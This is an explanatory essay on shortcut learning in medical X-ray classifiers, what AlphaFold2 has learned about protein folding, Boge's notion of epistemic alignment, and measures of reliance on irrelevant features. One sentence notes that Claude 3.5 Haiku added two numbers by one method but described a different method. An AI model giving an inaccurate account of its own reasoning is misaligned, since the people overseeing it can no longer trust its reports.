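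### Shortcuts in newer medical models

A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading COVID-19 scans, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. Researchers at Dartmouth Health found the problem in knee X-rays too, where networks could seemingly predict whether people drank beer by picking up on things like differences in equipment between clinics. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) warns about classifiers that learn to read the hospital code in the corner of an image. Large hospitals may pass such classifiers on to small clinics whose scanners print a different code or none.

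A shortcut can also be medically meaningful. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls the drain a typical shortcut for classifiers of this condition. Such a classifier could do well on average and still miss untreated patients, who need it most. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2026) likewise warns that strong average scores can hide weaker performance in medically important cases.

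*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use one disease as a sign of another. The researchers used image-generating software to add one finding to X-rays that had none, then compared existing models' predictions for the two versions. Adding one finding generally raised the models' estimates for the others too. Even Ark+, the model least affected overall, ranked X-rays 20 to 58 percentiles higher for the other findings after the researchers added a lung mass.

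A model that raised its estimate for an enlarged heart may sometimes have been right, because the edits were imperfect. Radiologists who examined the edited images saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs, which often goes with heart trouble. For most other findings, the figure was 35% to 50%.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on both real and edited X-rays. It had a higher AUC than a similar model trained only on real ones, for all six findings on new images from the same source and for five of the six in external tests. But each edit added only one finding, and the new model learned a shortcut from this, tending to underestimate a finding when another was present.

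A model may also contain information about the hospital without relying on it, just as a probe can find an answer that a language model isn't using. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher removed most of the information about which hospital an image came from in a model for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, removing such information can do harm, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are.

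### Does AlphaFold2 know anything about folding?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold2's accuracy is well established. Entrants in the CASP contest predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released, and *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* reports that in 2020 its precision sometimes approached the expected error of the experiments.

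AlphaFold2 relies heavily on the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create pressure for the other to change. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other.

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge divides the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the shape, how the chain folds so quickly, and how to work out the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 answers only the last. Its training objective mainly measures how far the atoms in a predicted structure are from their true positions, and has no term for the mechanism of folding.

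AlphaFold2 may have learned something about the physics of protein folding. In a cell, a protein settles into a low-energy shape, so a good enough energy function could in principle identify the right shape without evolutionary data. But there are far too many possible shapes to try them all. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 has learned such a function and uses evolutionary data to find roughly where to search.

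To test this, the researchers withheld the evolutionary data and gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence with one candidate structure at a time, for 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. They scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold2's two confidence measures by the similarity between its output and the candidate. The rank correlation between these scores and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for the task, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the Rosetta software. AlphaFold2 could therefore identify good structures that it couldn't find by itself. When it had neither evolutionary data nor a candidate, its predictions averaged only 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

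AlphaFold2 may have seen some of the 133 proteins in training, so a second test, on proteins from the 2020 contest, is important. In that test, it was better at picking good candidates than any method entered for that task.

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that is at its best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is. They say that it isn't literal physical energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* also reports evidence of a learned energy function, but describes it as unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima, which correspond to stable shapes. Judging finished shapes well doesn't require knowing how a chain gets from unfolded to folded, so the result gives a possible clue to Boge's question about forces but hardly any to the question about speed.

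### Epistemic alignment

In AI ethics, the alignment problem is how to make a system's objectives fit human values. Boge uses "epistemic alignment" for the fit between a system's objective and the aims of the research it serves. Those aims, which Boge calls epistemically final values, may be truth, knowledge or understanding, depending on the project. Predictive accuracy and simplicity are instrumental values, which researchers want because they help achieve the final ones.

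In level one misalignment, researchers knowingly train a model for an instrumental value instead of their final aim. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, which was trained to predict structures accurately, while the wider field wants to understand how proteins fold. Boge finds this tolerable because AlphaFold2's predictions have given biologists knowledge, predicting structures is a reasonable project in itself, and Roney and Ovchinnikov's result suggests that researchers might one day extract clues about the folding mechanism from the network.

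In level two misalignment, nobody notices the mismatch. Boge's example is the autoencoder, a type of network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Physicists have used autoencoders to search for signs of unknown particles. If an autoencoder has trained only on ordinary images, any image it rebuilds badly should be unusual. Early results looked promising, but the "unusual" test images also happened to be more complex, and the autoencoder had been measuring complexity. When another team swapped the two sets and trained it on the complex images, it failed to detect the simple ones as unusual.

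The team traced the fault to the training objective, which squared the error at each pixel. If a bright pixel has a value of 1 and a dim one has a value of 0.1, leaving out the bright pixel gives a squared error of 1² = 1, while leaving out the dim one gives 0.1² = 0.01. The autoencoder could therefore reduce its error far more by rebuilding bright pixels than by rebuilding the rest of the image.

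Boge considers this level worse because the system seems to provide the knowledge researchers want, and it may mislead them for a long time. The COVID-19 classifiers fit this description, although Boge doesn't discuss them. The training data caused their mismatch, which Boge's account allows for.

Boge's two levels, however, differ in what researchers know, not in how the system works. The COVID-19 classifiers relied on the same markers before and after DeGrave and colleagues identified them. The distinction therefore helps researchers judge how badly a system might mislead its users, but not whether its process is sound.

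Whether a model's method is sound is a separate question from whether its explanation is faithful. A classifier that replied "COVID-19, because of the style of the side marker" could be describing its method faithfully and still be useless at a new hospital. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite problem when it added 36 and 59 by a reasonable method but described a different one.

### Measuring reliance on irrelevant features

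*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes the Justification Deficit, a measure of how far a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. It is meant to detect faults like that of a network that is almost certain a patient is healthy but becomes unsure when someone swaps a side marker on the X-ray. On two sets of test data, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit, and standard training routinely made models more accurate but their predictions less justified.

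Both sets had a known causal structure, which is the hardest requirement to meet. To apply the measure to chest X-rays, someone would have to know which features are irrelevant. It is easy to tell that a side marker is irrelevant, but harder to tell whether a patient's sex or the type of scanner is, because these may reflect real differences in who falls ill or how severely. A feature that nobody has thought of can't count towards the deficit.

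The definition of "causally irrelevant" also matters. AlphaFold2 relies on mutations in a protein's distant relatives, which are excellent evidence of the protein's shape because that shape influenced which mutations survived. But the mutations don't make the protein fold, so a strict reading would count them as irrelevant. Similarly, cloudy lungs are evidence of COVID-19 but don't cause it. A useful measure would have to accept evidence of this kind and reject a marker that merely accompanies the disease in one collection of images.

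### Familiar data and changed conditions

A shortcut can score as well as a sound method on familiar data, as the COVID-19 classifiers' near-perfect AUCs show. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies reliabilism to this problem and concludes that a system should be judged by its reliability in actual use, which is often lower than its accuracy on test data.

AlphaFold2 has done much better under changed conditions. The contest tested it on unreleased structures, and Duran (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, notes that it can reach atomic accuracy even where no similar structure is known. That is much stronger evidence of a sound process than a high score on familiar proteins would be. However, its predictions become much worse without evolutionary data, and some proteins have few known relatives. Even without those data, AlphaFold2's confidence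 tracked the quality of candidate structures, so users may at least get some warning that a prediction is poor.

Testing a model under new conditions exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer coincides with the right answer. The COVID-19 classifiers would have kept their scores at a new hospital where the same markers happened to accompany the same diagnoses. Swapping the markers exposed the shortcut, and the researchers tried it because saliency maps had led them to suspect the markers. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend examining what a medical model relies on before any hospital uses it, as well as testing it on patients from elsewhere.
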